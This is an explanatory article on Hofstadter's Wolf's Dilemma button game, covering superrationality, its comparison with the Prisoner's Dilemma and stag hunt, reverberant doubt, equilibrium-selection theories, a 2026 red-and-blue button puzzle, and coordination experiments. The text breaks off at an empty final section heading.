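# Wolf's Dilemma: Hofstadter's button game in which one defector ruins everyone who held back

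## The game and where it came from

Wolf's Dilemma is a thought experiment in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published it in 1985 and named it after the friend who invented it, the logician Bob Wolf. Twenty people each choose between a small guaranteed sum and a much larger one that they receive only if all twenty choose it.

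Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, gives the rules. Twenty people from one high-school graduating class sit in separate cubicles around the country, and none of them knows which classmates the others are. Each cubicle has a chair and, on an otherwise blank wall, one button with a line to a central computer. The players have ten minutes to think and no way to contact one another. Then a light comes on for ten seconds, during which each player either pushes the button or refrains. A minute later the computer pays out:

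- Anyone who pushed receives $100, whatever the others did.
- If nobody pushed, all twenty receive $1,000.
- If even one person pushed, everyone who refrained receives nothing.

If all twenty players refrain from pushing the button, each gets $1,000, for a total of $20,000. If one player pushes, that player gets $100 and the other nineteen get nothing, so the group's total falls to $100, the lowest possible. The lone pusher also gets $900 less than they would have by refraining. Each further push adds $100 to the total, up to $2,000 when everyone pushes.

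Hofstadter wrote a column called "Metamagical Themas" for *Scientific American* in the early 1980s. His June 1983 column, which the magazine lists as "The calculus of cooperation is tested through a lottery", was about cooperation between people who cannot communicate. The button game first appeared two years later, in the postscript he added when he reprinted the column in his book *Metamagical Themas*.

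### The letter to twenty friends

The column reported an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known puzzle in game theory. Two players each choose, without conferring, to cooperate or defect. In the version Hofstadter used, both get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for one letter, C or D, which would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. The magazine provided the money. The friends were to telephone their answers the day the letter came, consult nobody, and try to make as much money as they could for themselves rather than beat the others. Each would earn 19 × $3 = $57 if all cooperated and 19 × $1 = $19 if all defected.

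Defecting earns more whatever the others do. If k of the other nineteen players cooperate, a cooperator collects 3k dollars and a defector collects 5k + (19 − k), or 4k + 19. The defector therefore earns k + 19 dollars more, which is at least $19. Dorothy Denning gave roughly this argument when she defected. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for showing how well cooperation does when the same players meet repeatedly, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. Martin Gardner, who had written the magazine's mathematical column before Hofstadter, defected reluctantly. Fourteen people defected and earned $43 each ($5 from each of six cooperators and $1 from each of thirteen fellow defectors), while six cooperated and earned $15 each.

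Hofstadter had expected most of his friends to cooperate. Even those who did disappointed him, because he thought they had the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather buy the Brooklyn Bridge than sell it, Charles Brenner did not want to go down in print as a defector, and Chris Morgan had tossed a coin. Hofstadter had hoped they would cooperate because of what he named *superrationality*, the idea that reasoners who know they are alike should choose as if they will all choose the same. Players who think this way compare only two outcomes, $57 for everyone and $19 for everyone, and so they cooperate. The idea is controversial because no player's choice affects anyone else's.

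Bob Wolf sided with the defectors. He called the letter's game "a paradox with no rational solution", inferred that nobody could know what the others would do, and said that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter found this incoherent, because Wolf had denied that there was a rational answer and then derived one. But Wolf's inference was stronger than Hofstadter allowed, because a defector comes out ahead however many of the others cooperate, so Wolf didn't need to know what they would do. Neither man persuaded the other, and Wolf came up with the button game as Hofstadter kept questioning him.

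In the button game, Wolf could no longer defend his choice without some opinion of the other players, because refraining is $900 better than pushing if the other nineteen all refrain and $100 worse if any of them pushes. Hofstadter said at once that he would refrain, and thought it obvious. Wolf said he would push with no qualms, even if all his co-players were logicians, because he thought there was enough "flakiness" in people that he would rather not rely on nineteen of them. Hofstadter replied that Wolf would then be the best example of the flakiness he was worried about. Still, the game bothered Hofstadter, because a slight doubt about the others seemed able to grow until everyone pushed, an effect he called reverberant doubt.

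### The two games side by side

The differences are easiest to see with two players. In the tables below, each cell gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| You defect | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

**Wolf's Dilemma for two**

| | Other refrains | Other pushes |
|---|---|---|
| You refrain | $1,000, $1,000 | $0, $100 |
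| You push | $100, $0 | $100, $100 |

*The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) uses the standard game theory names for the four payoffs. R is the reward when both cooperate, T the temptation that a lone defector receives, P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator. A Prisoner's Dilemma has T > R > P > S, which in the article is 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. If refraining counts as cooperating, the two-player Wolf's Dilemma has R = 1,000, T and P both equal to 100, and S = 0.

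A *dominant move* pays at least as well as any other move whatever the other players do, and sometimes pays better. Defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it pays $5 rather than $3 against a cooperator, and $1 rather than $0 against a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls such a move strictly dominant, because it is better in every case. Wolf's Dilemma has no dominant move, since a player does better to refrain if everyone else refrains but to push if anyone else pushes.

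A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, in which both players defect, even though both would prefer that they both cooperate. Wolf's Dilemma has two equilibria in which the players make definite choices, even with twenty players. In one, everyone refrains, and anyone who switched would drop from $1,000 to $100. In the other, everyone pushes, and anyone who switched would drop from $100 to nothing. A mix of pushers and refrainers is not an equilibrium, because each refrainer gets nothing and would get $100 by pushing.

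Wolf's Dilemma is a *stag hunt*, or assurance game, in which one move is safe and the other pays more only if enough players make it. The story comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, though any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) values the hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag at 4, and hunting the stag alone at 0. The hare corresponds to the $100 in Wolf's Dilemma. Skyrms notes that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma means choosing less rather than more, whereas the rational choice in a stag hunt depends on what a player believes about the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some game theorists object to the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of cooperation because its cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium, so the problem of reaching it would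 have no solution. That objection doesn't apply to Wolf's Dilemma, because twenty people who all expected the others to refrain would have good reason to refrain too.

Refraining becomes riskier as the number of players grows. Suppose a cautious player has no information and treats each of the others as equally likely to make either move. In Skyrms's hunt, this player chooses the hare, which is worth 3, over the stag, which is worth 2 on average. In the two-player Wolf's Dilemma, the same player refrains, because refraining is worth $500 on average and pushing is worth $100. But with nineteen others, the chance that all of them refrain is 1 in 2¹⁹, or 1 in 524,288, so refraining is worth about a fifth of a cent on average. Skyrms finds the same worry in David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy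 gives the example of a lake that a single polluter would spoil, and says that at fifty-fifty odds only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate.

Hofstadter explained the difference between the two games in terms of hope and fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he wrote, a player is drawn to defect by the hope that the other will choose differently, because a lone defector gets $5 while two cooperators get only $3 each. In Wolf's Dilemma, a lone pusher gets $100 instead of the $1,000 that everyone gets if nobody pushes, so the only reason to push is the fear that somebody else will. Nobody can gain by exploiting the others, and a person who pushes need not be greedy. Hofstadter's account is right about Wolf's Dilemma but a little too neat about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where fear is also a reason to defect, because a player who is sure that the other will defect gets $1 by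 defecting and nothing by cooperating.

### The Platonia Dilemma

The June 1983 column opened with another game for twenty people, the Platonia Dilemma, which is easy to confuse with Wolf's. An oil trillionaire named S. N. Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one does, the sender receives a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. The players may not contact one another or share the prize.

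Sending a telegram is a dominant move, because a player who stays silent cannot win, but if all twenty send one, they all lose. Superrational players cannot solve this by settling on a single move, because nobody wins if no one sends a telegram either. Hofstadter's answer was for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. The chance of exactly one telegram is then (19/20)¹⁹, about 38%, and each player's chance of the billion is a little under 2%. Players in Wolf's Dilemma don't need a die, because if nobody presses the button, everyone receives $1,000, the most any player can get.

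### The Russian-roulette versions

Wolf's willingness to push startled Hofstadter. To see how far it went, Hofstadter made up a version in which the players risk death. The twenty classmates are strapped to chairs, each with a revolver at the head. Anyone who pushes has a 10% risk of death. If N people refrain, each of them has a risk of 1/N². The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.1 for each pusher plus 1/N for the refrainers together (N × 1/N²).

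| People who refrain (N) | Risk to each refrainer | Expected deaths among all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.90 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 2.03 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.05 |

Refraining and pushing are equally risky when N² = 10, or N ≈ 3.16. With three refrainers, each faces an 11.1% risk, slightly above a pusher's 10%, but with four the risk falls to 6.25%. A player who is confident that at least three others will refrain should therefore refrain too. If everybody takes the apparently safe option and pushes, the expected number of deaths is 2. One, two or three refrainers raise that number, while four or more lower it. If all twenty refrain, it falls to 0.05.

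Hofstadter wrote that many people, sensing how circular the problem is, give up and decide to push. He based this on people's responses to a description of the game and on similar real situations, and he admitted that he had never seen anyone actually face the choice. If he was right about them, they were being much more pessimistic than Wolf was with his $100. In the revolver game, one pusher raises the risk to each of the other nineteen only from 1 in 400 to 1 in 361. If the players choose independently, refraining is safer as long as each of the others is more than about 18% likely to refrain. Even if all the others decided by tossing a coin, a refrainer's risk would be only about 1%, a tenth of a pusher's.

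Hofstadter also sketched a harsher version. Everyone lives if nobody pushes the button, but if anyone does, everyone who held back dies and each pusher has a 50% chance of survival. If all twenty push, ten die on average.

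## Should you refrain? The arguments on each side

Hofstadter's case for refraining is the superrational argument he had hoped his friends would apply to the letter. In the button game it goes like this:

1. All twenty players face the same problem.
2. Good reasoning about the same problem leads everyone to the same answer.
3. Therefore either all twenty refrain or all twenty push.
4. Everyone gets $1,000 if all refrain and $100 if all push, so each player should refrain.

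The players face the same rules and payoffs, but the right move depends on what the others will do, so someone who thinks well of the old class faces a different problem from someone who remembers them as fools. Hofstadter's letter helped his friends somewhat with this by telling them that they were all very bright, an assurance the twenty classmates in cubicles don't get. He later wished he had added that they were all very rational and that everyone had received the same message.

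Hofstadter used arithmetic to illustrate his claim that good reasoning leads to one answer. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her mind about what the boy wrote, but she doesn't think his answer has changed. Similarly, a player who works out that refraining is right learns something about the others without affecting them.

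This explains how choices can match without any contact, but it doesn't show that they will. If each of twenty pupils has a 95% chance of getting the sum right, the chance that all twenty do is about 36%, and in Wolf's Dilemma a single push ruins everyone who refrained. Being typical of the group doesn't guarantee that everyone will refrain either. Scott Buresh, one of the friends who received the letter, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others felt the same, and predicted six or seven cooperators. There were six. A player in Wolf's Dilemma who had the same mixed feelings would conclude that somebody was going to push.

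Readers raised similar doubts in the comments on gwern's *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012), a post on the online forum LessWrong. One commenter, thelittledoctor, accepted the argument for clones and ideal reasoners but not for human beings. Another, orthonormal, suggested that your decision in effect settles only what people who reason as you do will choose, so you have to estimate how many of them there are and what the rest will do. That works well enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each extra cooperator is worth money. In Wolf's Dilemma, nineteen like-minded refrainers get nothing if the twentieth person reasons differently and pushes. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, replied that people new to such problems have only their own decision as evidence of how others will handle them, and should give it a lot of weight. That may be right, but one decision is weak evidence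 that all nineteen others will do the same.

The step to "all refrain or all push" also leaves out dice, which would let players follow identical instructions and still make different moves. Suppose everyone refrains with the same probability q. All twenty refrain with probability q²⁰, and a given player pushes with probability 1 − q, so each player expects

1,000q²⁰ + 100(1 − q) dollars.

This comes to $1,000 at q = 1 and $100 at q = 0. Between them it falls to a minimum of about $28, near q = 0.76, because players who each refrain about three-quarters of the time almost never all refrain together, yet most of them still give up the $100. At q = 0.99 it is only about $819. Rolling the die therefore doesn't help, and superrational players should refrain.

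### Two formal versions

Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, turns the argument into a definition. In a symmetric game, where the players could swap places without changing anything, a "Hofstadter equilibrium" is the outcome with the highest payoff among those where everyone makes the same move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is mutual cooperation, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Fourny also describes a game in which two people each choose sushi or pizza. They get 2 each if both choose pizza, 1 each if both choose sushi, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing pizza is a Hofstadter equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone refraining in Wolf's Dilemma.

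Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, define a superrational player as one who is certain that all the others are of the same type and that they will all make the move that pays best if everyone makes it. They prove that if there is only one such move, and all the players are superrational and act accordingly, everyone will make it. If two moves are equally good, the players might split. Wolf's Dilemma has only one such move, refraining, because each player gets $1,000 if everyone refrains and $100 if everyone presses the button.

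Tohmé and Viglizzo need an extra rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who is certain that the other will cooperate could still earn more by defecting. The rule restricts superrational players to the move they expect from everyone else. Wolf's Dilemma doesn't need it, because anyone who is certain that the others will refrain earns most by refraining. That certainty is a demanding requirement, and the theorem doesn't cover players who are only 99% sure of one another.

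A player can also reach the same answer without predicting what anyone else will do. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) contrasts superrationality with an approach that John Roemer based on Immanuel Kant's ethics, in which people choose the move that would be best for everyone if everyone made it. A superrational player who learns that the others think differently is free to push, whereas a strict Kantian refrains even when somebody else is sure to push, and so gets nothing.

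### The fallacy of the twins

Many game theorists reject superrationality in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore (2007) calls it the "fallacy of the twins" in *Game Theory*, and in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* he attributes a version of it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. The objection is that the players choose independently. Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's, so she can't assume that he will match it. A rational Bob will make the dominant move and defect, and she should do the same. The argument for cooperating would be sound if Alice and Bob were identical twins whose genes fixed their behaviour, but Binmore says that the game would then have only one player.

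Hofstadter agreed that anyone who regards their decision as independent of the others' should defect, but he denied that rational players should regard it that way. The dispute over the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore about whether logic alone can link two separate people's decisions.

A player can refrain in Wolf's Dilemma without settling that quarrel. Binmore can rule out cooperation by Bob because defecting is a dominant move, but pushing the button isn't. "All refrain" is a Nash equilibrium, so a selfish player with ordinary views about cause and effect can refrain if they think there is more than a 10% chance that the other nineteen will too, because a 10% chance of $1,000 is worth $100.

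Part of the objection still holds. Refraining doesn't make anyone else refrain, and the fact that everyone would be better off trusting each other is not in itself a reason to trust them. Binmore says of the stag hunt that "trust can't be taken on trust". By his account, game theorists think people need a good reason to trust each other, but don't consider trust irrational.

### Wolf's case for pushing

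Pushing pays $100 whatever the others do. Refraining pays $1,000, but only if the other nineteen players, who may have nothing in common but a high school, all refrain too. If each of them refrains with probability p, and they decide independently, refraining is worth 1,000p¹⁹ dollars on average. That is more than $100 only if p is above 0.1^(1/19), or about 88.6%, and this threshold rises with the number of players.

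| Players | How likely each of the others must be to refrain | Average value of refraining if each is 95% likely to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | $950 |
| 10 | 77% | $630 |
| 20 | 88.6% | $377 |
| 100 | 98% | $6 |

A player who thinks each classmate is 95% likely to refrain should therefore refrain in a group of twenty and push in a group of a hundred. These figures also assume that every extra dollar is worth as much as the last, which isn't true for cautious people. If a player's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, $1,000 is only about 3.2 times as good as $100, and refraining makes sense only if each of the other nineteen is at least about 94% likely to refrain.

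Wolf can think well of people in general and still have reason to push. If one of the other nineteen decides by coin toss, as Chris Morgan did in the letter experiment, refraining is worth $500, even if the remaining eighteen are certain to refrain. With three coin-tossers it is worth $125. With four it is worth $62.50, so pushing is better, and it is not hard to imagine four undecided classmates among nineteen.

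The letter's game was far more forgiving. One defector cut each cooperator's pay from $57 to $54, whereas one person pushing the button in Wolf's Dilemma cuts each refrainer's pay from $1,000 to nothing. A cooperator in the letter's game still earned more than the $19 each player would get if everyone defected, provided at least seven of the other nineteen cooperated.

Two points count against Wolf. The first is that pushing requires acting within ten seconds, so a player who dozes off or can't decide counts as a refrainer, and flakiness does harm only when it leads someone to push. More importantly, the 88.6% figure assumes that the players decide independently, and Hofstadter's point about people thinking alike matters even if it falls well short of certainty. Suppose each player is 80% likely to refrain. If they decide independently, the other nineteen all refrain only about 1.4% of the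 time, and refraining is worth $14 on average. If they think so much alike that they always make the same move, the other nineteen all refrain 80% of the time, and refraining is worth $800 on average. Even a one-in-nine chance that the players think this much alike would make refraining the better bet. Hofstadter and Wolf could therefore agree on how reliable a typical classmate is and still disagree about whether to push, because they might differ on how strongly the classmates' doubts are correlated.

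Hofstadter's retort that Wolf was his own best example of flakiness is true, but it gives Wolf little reason to change his mind, since it is only more evidence that people are flaky. Hofstadter could argue that defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma undermine themselves, because they hope to exploit cooperators, and there will be none if everyone reasons as they do. But Wolf isn't hoping to exploit anyone. If the others reason as he does, they will push too, and he will have been right to take the $100.

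### Would it help to talk first?

Hofstadter's rules keep the players apart, but even if they could talk beforehand, promises to refrain might be worthless. In 1990 the economist Robert Aumann described a game in which such promises carry no information, even though both players would like to cooperate. Binmore makes the same argument with a stag hunt between Alice and Bob. They get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 4. Alice wants Bob to cooperate whatever she plans to do, because his cooperation raises her payoff from 0 to 5 if she cooperates and from 2 to 4 if she doesn't. She will promise to cooperate in either case, so Bob learns nothing from the promise.

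Wolf's Dilemma lacks the feature that makes Alice's promise worthless. Someone who plans to push gets $100 whatever the others do, so they gain nothing by persuading others to refrain, while someone who plans to refrain gets $1,000 only if everyone else refrains too. If a classmate urges everyone to hold back, the natural explanation is that they plan to do the same.

Talking could help even if one player admitted in a roll-call to planning to push. The other nineteen could then push as well and collect $100 each instead of nothing, and the player who made the admission would still get $100.

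The promises would still not be fully reliable. Someone who plans to push has no financial motive to lie but no motive to tell the truth either, and might promise to refrain out of embarrassment. A player who promises sincerely could also end up pushing, because they have ten minutes alone in a cubicle to wonder whether the other nineteen were sincere.

### The red and blue buttons

A similar puzzle spread across social media in the spring of 2026. Everyone on earth votes in private by pressing a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives, but if fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. Tim Urban, who posts on X as waitbutwhy, put the question to his followers on 24 April, and Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, reports more than 22.5 million views. An earlier version, from August 2023, used pills instead of buttons, and about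 65% of more than 68,000 voters chose blue. The 2026 vote was running at 57.9% blue when a user quoted it in the *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* (2026) on The Motte, a discussion forum. According to Open Forum's *Them or us?*, most people find the answer extremely obvious but disagree about which colour it is, much as Hofstadter and Wolf disagreed about whether to push.

Pressing red is safe, like pushing in Wolf's Dilemma, and pressing blue works only if enough other people do it. But blue needs only a majority, so if the world voted as those respondents did, everyone would live. If each player in Wolf's Dilemma refrained with the same 57.9% probability, the other nineteen would all refrain about once in 32,000 games, and refraining would be worth about three cents. The worst case in the button puzzle is a vote just short of a majority for blue, which kills about four billion people,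 while the worst case in Wolf's Dilemma is a single push.

Universal caution also does no harm in the newer puzzle, since nobody dies if everyone presses red, as Kreuder (2026) points out in *Pressing the Button*. In Wolf's Dilemma, if all twenty players push, each ends up with $900 less than they could have had. For people who care only about their own survival, red is a dominant move, so the case for blue has to rest on concern for others. In Kreuder's version of that case, some people will almost certainly press blue, morality may require taking a risk to save them, and pressing red may show callousness or cynicism. A defender of red can answer that risking your life for a minute change in other people's chances is reckless, and that doing so would be admirable but not obligatory. Refraining in Wolf's Dilemma needs no such moral defence, because a player can refrain purely for the $1,000.

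Superrational players have no basis for choosing between red and blue, because everyone is saved if all choose red or all choose blue. The colour puzzle therefore fails Tohmé and Viglizzo's condition that only one move be best when everyone makes it. Wolf's Dilemma meets that condition, so superrational players would know which move to make.

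## Can a small doubt make everyone push?

The reverberant doubt that bothered Hofstadter in Wolf's Dilemma grows like this:

1. Everyone would do best if nobody pushed, so you plan to refrain.
2. One of the twenty might waver slightly, and this worries you enough to make you waver slightly too.
3. If you are wavering, the others probably are as well, so you now have nineteen hesitant players to worry about instead of one.
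4. With so many hesitating, it seems quite likely that at least one will push, so you should push.
5. The others must be thinking the same thing, so most or all of them will push, and that settles it.

You learn nothing new about your classmates along the way. Hofstadter added that cleverer players are at greater risk because they see the danger sooner. A group of "amiable slowpokes" might all refrain and collect $1,000 each, while sharp logicians reason themselves into pushing.

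The economist Thomas Schelling had described much the same spiral in 1960, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but either might shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot out of fear.

### How much doubt does it take?

Suppose that each of the other nineteen players pushes with the same small probability, independently of the rest.

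| Chance that each of the others pushes | Chance that at least one of them pushes | Average value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | $826 |
| 5% | 62% | $377 |
| 10% | 86% | $135 |
| 12% | 91% | $88 |

The argument goes wrong at the fourth step. Hofstadter is right that a little hesitation in everyone makes it likely that somebody will push, but a player should push only if the chance that somebody else will is above 90%. If each of the others has a 5% chance of pushing, somebody probably will push, but refraining still pays almost four times as much as pushing on average.

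If the players then think about one another's reasoning, a small doubt shrinks. A player who thinks each classmate has a 5% chance of pushing should refrain, and so should classmates who think the same. Once they all realise this, they have less reason to doubt one another than at the start. The doubt grows only if it starts above about 11.4% per player, because refraining is the better choice only when each of the others is more than about 88.6% likely to refrain.

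### When players can't be sure what the others see

A different kind of tiny doubt, about how much the safe move pays, can still make everyone push. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies players who each see only an estimate of this amount. The true amount is the same for everyone, but each player's estimate has a small, independent error. Before seeing their estimates, the players consider every amount equally likely over a range that runs from below zero to above the prize.

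With Wolf's twenty players and $1,000 prize, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A player whose estimate is above $1,000 pushes, because refraining can't pay more than $1,000.
2. A player whose estimate is exactly $1,000 knows that anyone with a higher one will push. Refraining therefore pays only if the other nineteen estimates are all lower. Each of the twenty players is equally likely to have the highest estimate, so the chance of this is 1 in 20, and refraining is worth at most $50. This player pushes too.
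3. The same goes for a player whose estimate is slightly below $1,000. The level above which everyone pushes therefore falls a little, and the argument starts again from the new level.
4. It stops only when the safe payoff has fallen to $50, the most that refraining can be worth to a player at the borderline.

A similar argument starts from the lowest estimates of the payoff for pushing. Players who expect to lose money by pushing will refrain, which reassures players with slightly higher estimates, so they refrain too, and so on up to $50. In general, players refrain if the safe payoff is below 1/n of the prize, where n is the number of players. At Hofstadter's $100, twenty players push, while nine or fewer would refrain.

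The size of the errors makes no difference. Suppose every estimate is within one cent of the truth and yours is $100. You know that nobody's estimate is above $100.02. But a player who did see $100.02 would have to allow for someone seeing $100.04, who would have to allow for $100.06. After 45,000 steps, the chain reaches $1,000. The players all know almost exactly what the safe move pays, but they don't have *common knowledge* of it, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

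No real player thinks 45,000 steps ahead, and van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau assumed his hunters were far less rational than their own players. Their argument still supports Hofstadter's remark about clever players to some extent. Slowpokes who see about $100 and think no further have no reason to worry about people who see $1,000. But cleverness can also help, because the same kind of reasoning would lead perfect logicians to refrain if there were only nine players or if pushing paid $40.

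Everyone in Wolf's Dilemma knows that pushing pays exactly $100, but players can differ in how much a sure $100 matters to them, so they can misjudge one another. *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty* (Morris and Shin, 2002) uses differences of this kind to give Hofstadter's phrase "reverberant doubt" a precise meaning. In the paper's game, people decide whether to contribute to a project that succeeds only if enough of them do. Each person's cost of contributing has a part that is the same for everyone and a small part that is specific to that person. In Wolf's Dilemma, the shared part could be how much the class in general likes a sure thing, and the personal part could be one player's need for money to pay overdue rent.

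A player on the borderline between contributing and opting out can't tell whether the others have higher or lower costs. Morris and Shin prove that this player should treat every possible number of contributors as equally likely, from none to all. With nineteen others, that again gives a 1 in 20 chance that they all refrain. The chance stays the same as the personal differences shrink towards zero.

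Morris and Shin begin with a puzzle that the economist Lawrence Summers put to an audience in January 2000. Everyone present has lent him $10. Those who leave the money with him earn $1 if he stays solvent and lose the $10 if he doesn't, while those who withdraw get their money back. If a single withdrawal would bankrupt him, Summers expected everyone to withdraw, because someone would reason that someone else would. If he could survive withdrawals by a third of the lenders, he thought they would probably keep their money in. Morris and Shin calculate that in their model the lenders would still withdraw, because they are risking $10 to gain $1. The trade-off is much more favorable for Wolf's players, who give up $100 for the chance of $1,000.

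### When the temptations are independent

Van Damme and Carlsson contrast their main result with a hunt in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare too good to pass up. In Wolf's Dilemma, this would be like each classmate having a small chance of needing $100 so badly that they push regardless. The rest can still refrain as long as there is at least a 10% chance that none of the other nineteen is in need. With twenty players, this holds if each one's chance of being in need is at most 11.4%. If that chance is 5%, refraining makes sense in groups of up to 45. If it is 1%, refraining makes sense in groups of up to 230.

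Everyone pushing is still an equilibrium in this version, so the players could either refrain or push. Morris and Shin likewise find that both outcomes are possible if everyone knows the shared part of the cost and only the personal parts are uncertain.

Players can calculate and accept the risk that a few classmates are desperate. A temptation that everyone feels to nearly the same degree is harder to deal with, because a player who is almost tempted enough to push has good reason to think that somebody else is slightly more tempted. Thinking alike helps people refrain if all twenty are certain to make the same move. But if they are only almost alike, those near the borderline can choose differently, and one push ruins everyone who refrained.

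Van Damme and Carlsson don't think theory alone can settle which version is right, because that depends on the situation. Wolf's classmates probably have both kinds of temptation. Hofstadter's argument relies on the shared kind, since he infers the others' hesitation from his own.

### Four rules for choosing an equilibrium

Since "all refrain" and "all push" are both Nash equilibria, game theorists need another reason to expect one rather than the other. They call this the problem of *equilibrium selection*. The simplest answer is that players will choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining can support this answer. The players know they would persuade one another to refrain if they could speak, so they can reach the same conclusion without speaking.

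Van Damme and Carlsson are not convinced. They ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but they think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. But the bet is much harsher than Wolf's Dilemma, because you need to be at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept, while a player in Wolf's Dilemma needs to be only 10% sure that all the others will refrain.

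They compare four rules that take this kind of risk into account:

- Werner Güth's rule treats the other players as a block who will all make the same move. Players refrain if the safe payoff is less than half the prize, however many of them there are.
- John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's rule also starts with players who expect the others to move together, but who differ in how likely they think it is that the others will all refrain. If their estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, nine in ten will be above the 10% needed to make refraining worthwhile. Each player then faces nineteen others who each refrain with a 90% chance, and refraining is worth $135.
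- Güth and Bernd Kalkofen's rule in effect has each player imagine that all the others are tossing coins.
- Van Damme and Carlsson's own rule is the 1/n threshold.

| Rule | Twenty players refrain if the safe payoff is below | Largest group that refrains when it is $100 | Choice in Wolf's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth | $500 | No limit | Refrain |
| Harsanyi and Selten | About $110 | 22 | Refrain |
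| Van Damme and Carlsson | $50 | 9 | Push |
| Güth and Kalkofen | A fifth of a cent | 4 | Push |

With two players, all four rules put the limit at $500. They disagree in larger groups because they make different assumptions about how closely the others' choices are linked. Harsanyi and Selten's rule only just favours refraining, and would favour pushing if three more people joined. But their full theory gives priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone and uses this rule only when that doesn't settle the choice, so it favours refraining in a group of any size.

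### What people do in experiments

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiment on this kind of problem in 1990. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7. Choosing 1 paid a sure $0.70, and choosing 7 paid only $0.10 if somebody else chose 1. The students played ten rounds and usually learned only the lowest choice in their group after each one.

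Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had dropped to the lowest level. The researchers then made effort free, and 84% chose 7 straight away, which suggests that they understood the game. When the original payoffs returned, 84% had dropped to 1 within five rounds. Some of the same students then played in pairs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest level within seven rounds, while the choices of those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

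Doubt did spread through the large groups, but it took several rounds and the students had evidence for it. They could see when a single low choice had wasted everyone else's effort. Wolf's Dilemma has only one round, so the fairest comparison is with the students' first choices. These were already too varied for any large group to have earned the full $1.30.

A 2009 experiment in seven schools in Tyrol, Austria, avoided the problem of repeated rounds by having each pupil play once in a pair and once in a group of five. The analysis covers 727 pupils aged 9 to 18. In one version, the safe choice was worth 8 points, while the risky choice was worth 13 if everyone in the group chose it and 1 if anyone didn't. In pairs 52% took the risk, but in groups of five only about 14% did. Age had no consistent effect across versions. This doesn't support the idea that better reasoners are more likely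 to play safe, though age is only a rough guide to reasoning ability.

Kim, Min and Wooders (2024), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, came closer to Wolf's group size. They recruited 150 people for online games in groups of 20 or 10. Taking part paid €8 if enough others also took part, and nothing otherwise. Staying out gave a 50% chance of €8. Participants played four rounds with different requirements and heard no results between rounds. In groups of 20, 95% took part when five participants were enough, 90% when nine were needed, 72% when thirteen were needed, and 43% when seventeen were needed. When staying out gave a 75% chance of €8, the last figure fell to 29%. Groups of 10 behaved much like groups of 20 when the same proportion had to take part, so group size mattered less than the share of people who could drop out without spoiling the result.

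These players took part more often than Morris and Shin's theory predicts. When success required thirteen participants, a player who considered every number of participants equally likely would see only a 40% chance that at least twelve of the other nineteen would take part, so the 50% lottery would be the better choice. Yet 72% of players took part. The researchers had set "participate" as the default button, which may have encouraged some of them.

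Models of this kind can still describe behaviour well if researchers don't assume how much players differ. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) ran one-shot coordination games in which people could choose a sure payment instead. The researchers estimated from the results how much players differed, and found that their models fitted people's choices, while the ordinary Nash equilibria didn't.

### How close do the experiments come to Wolf's Dilemma?

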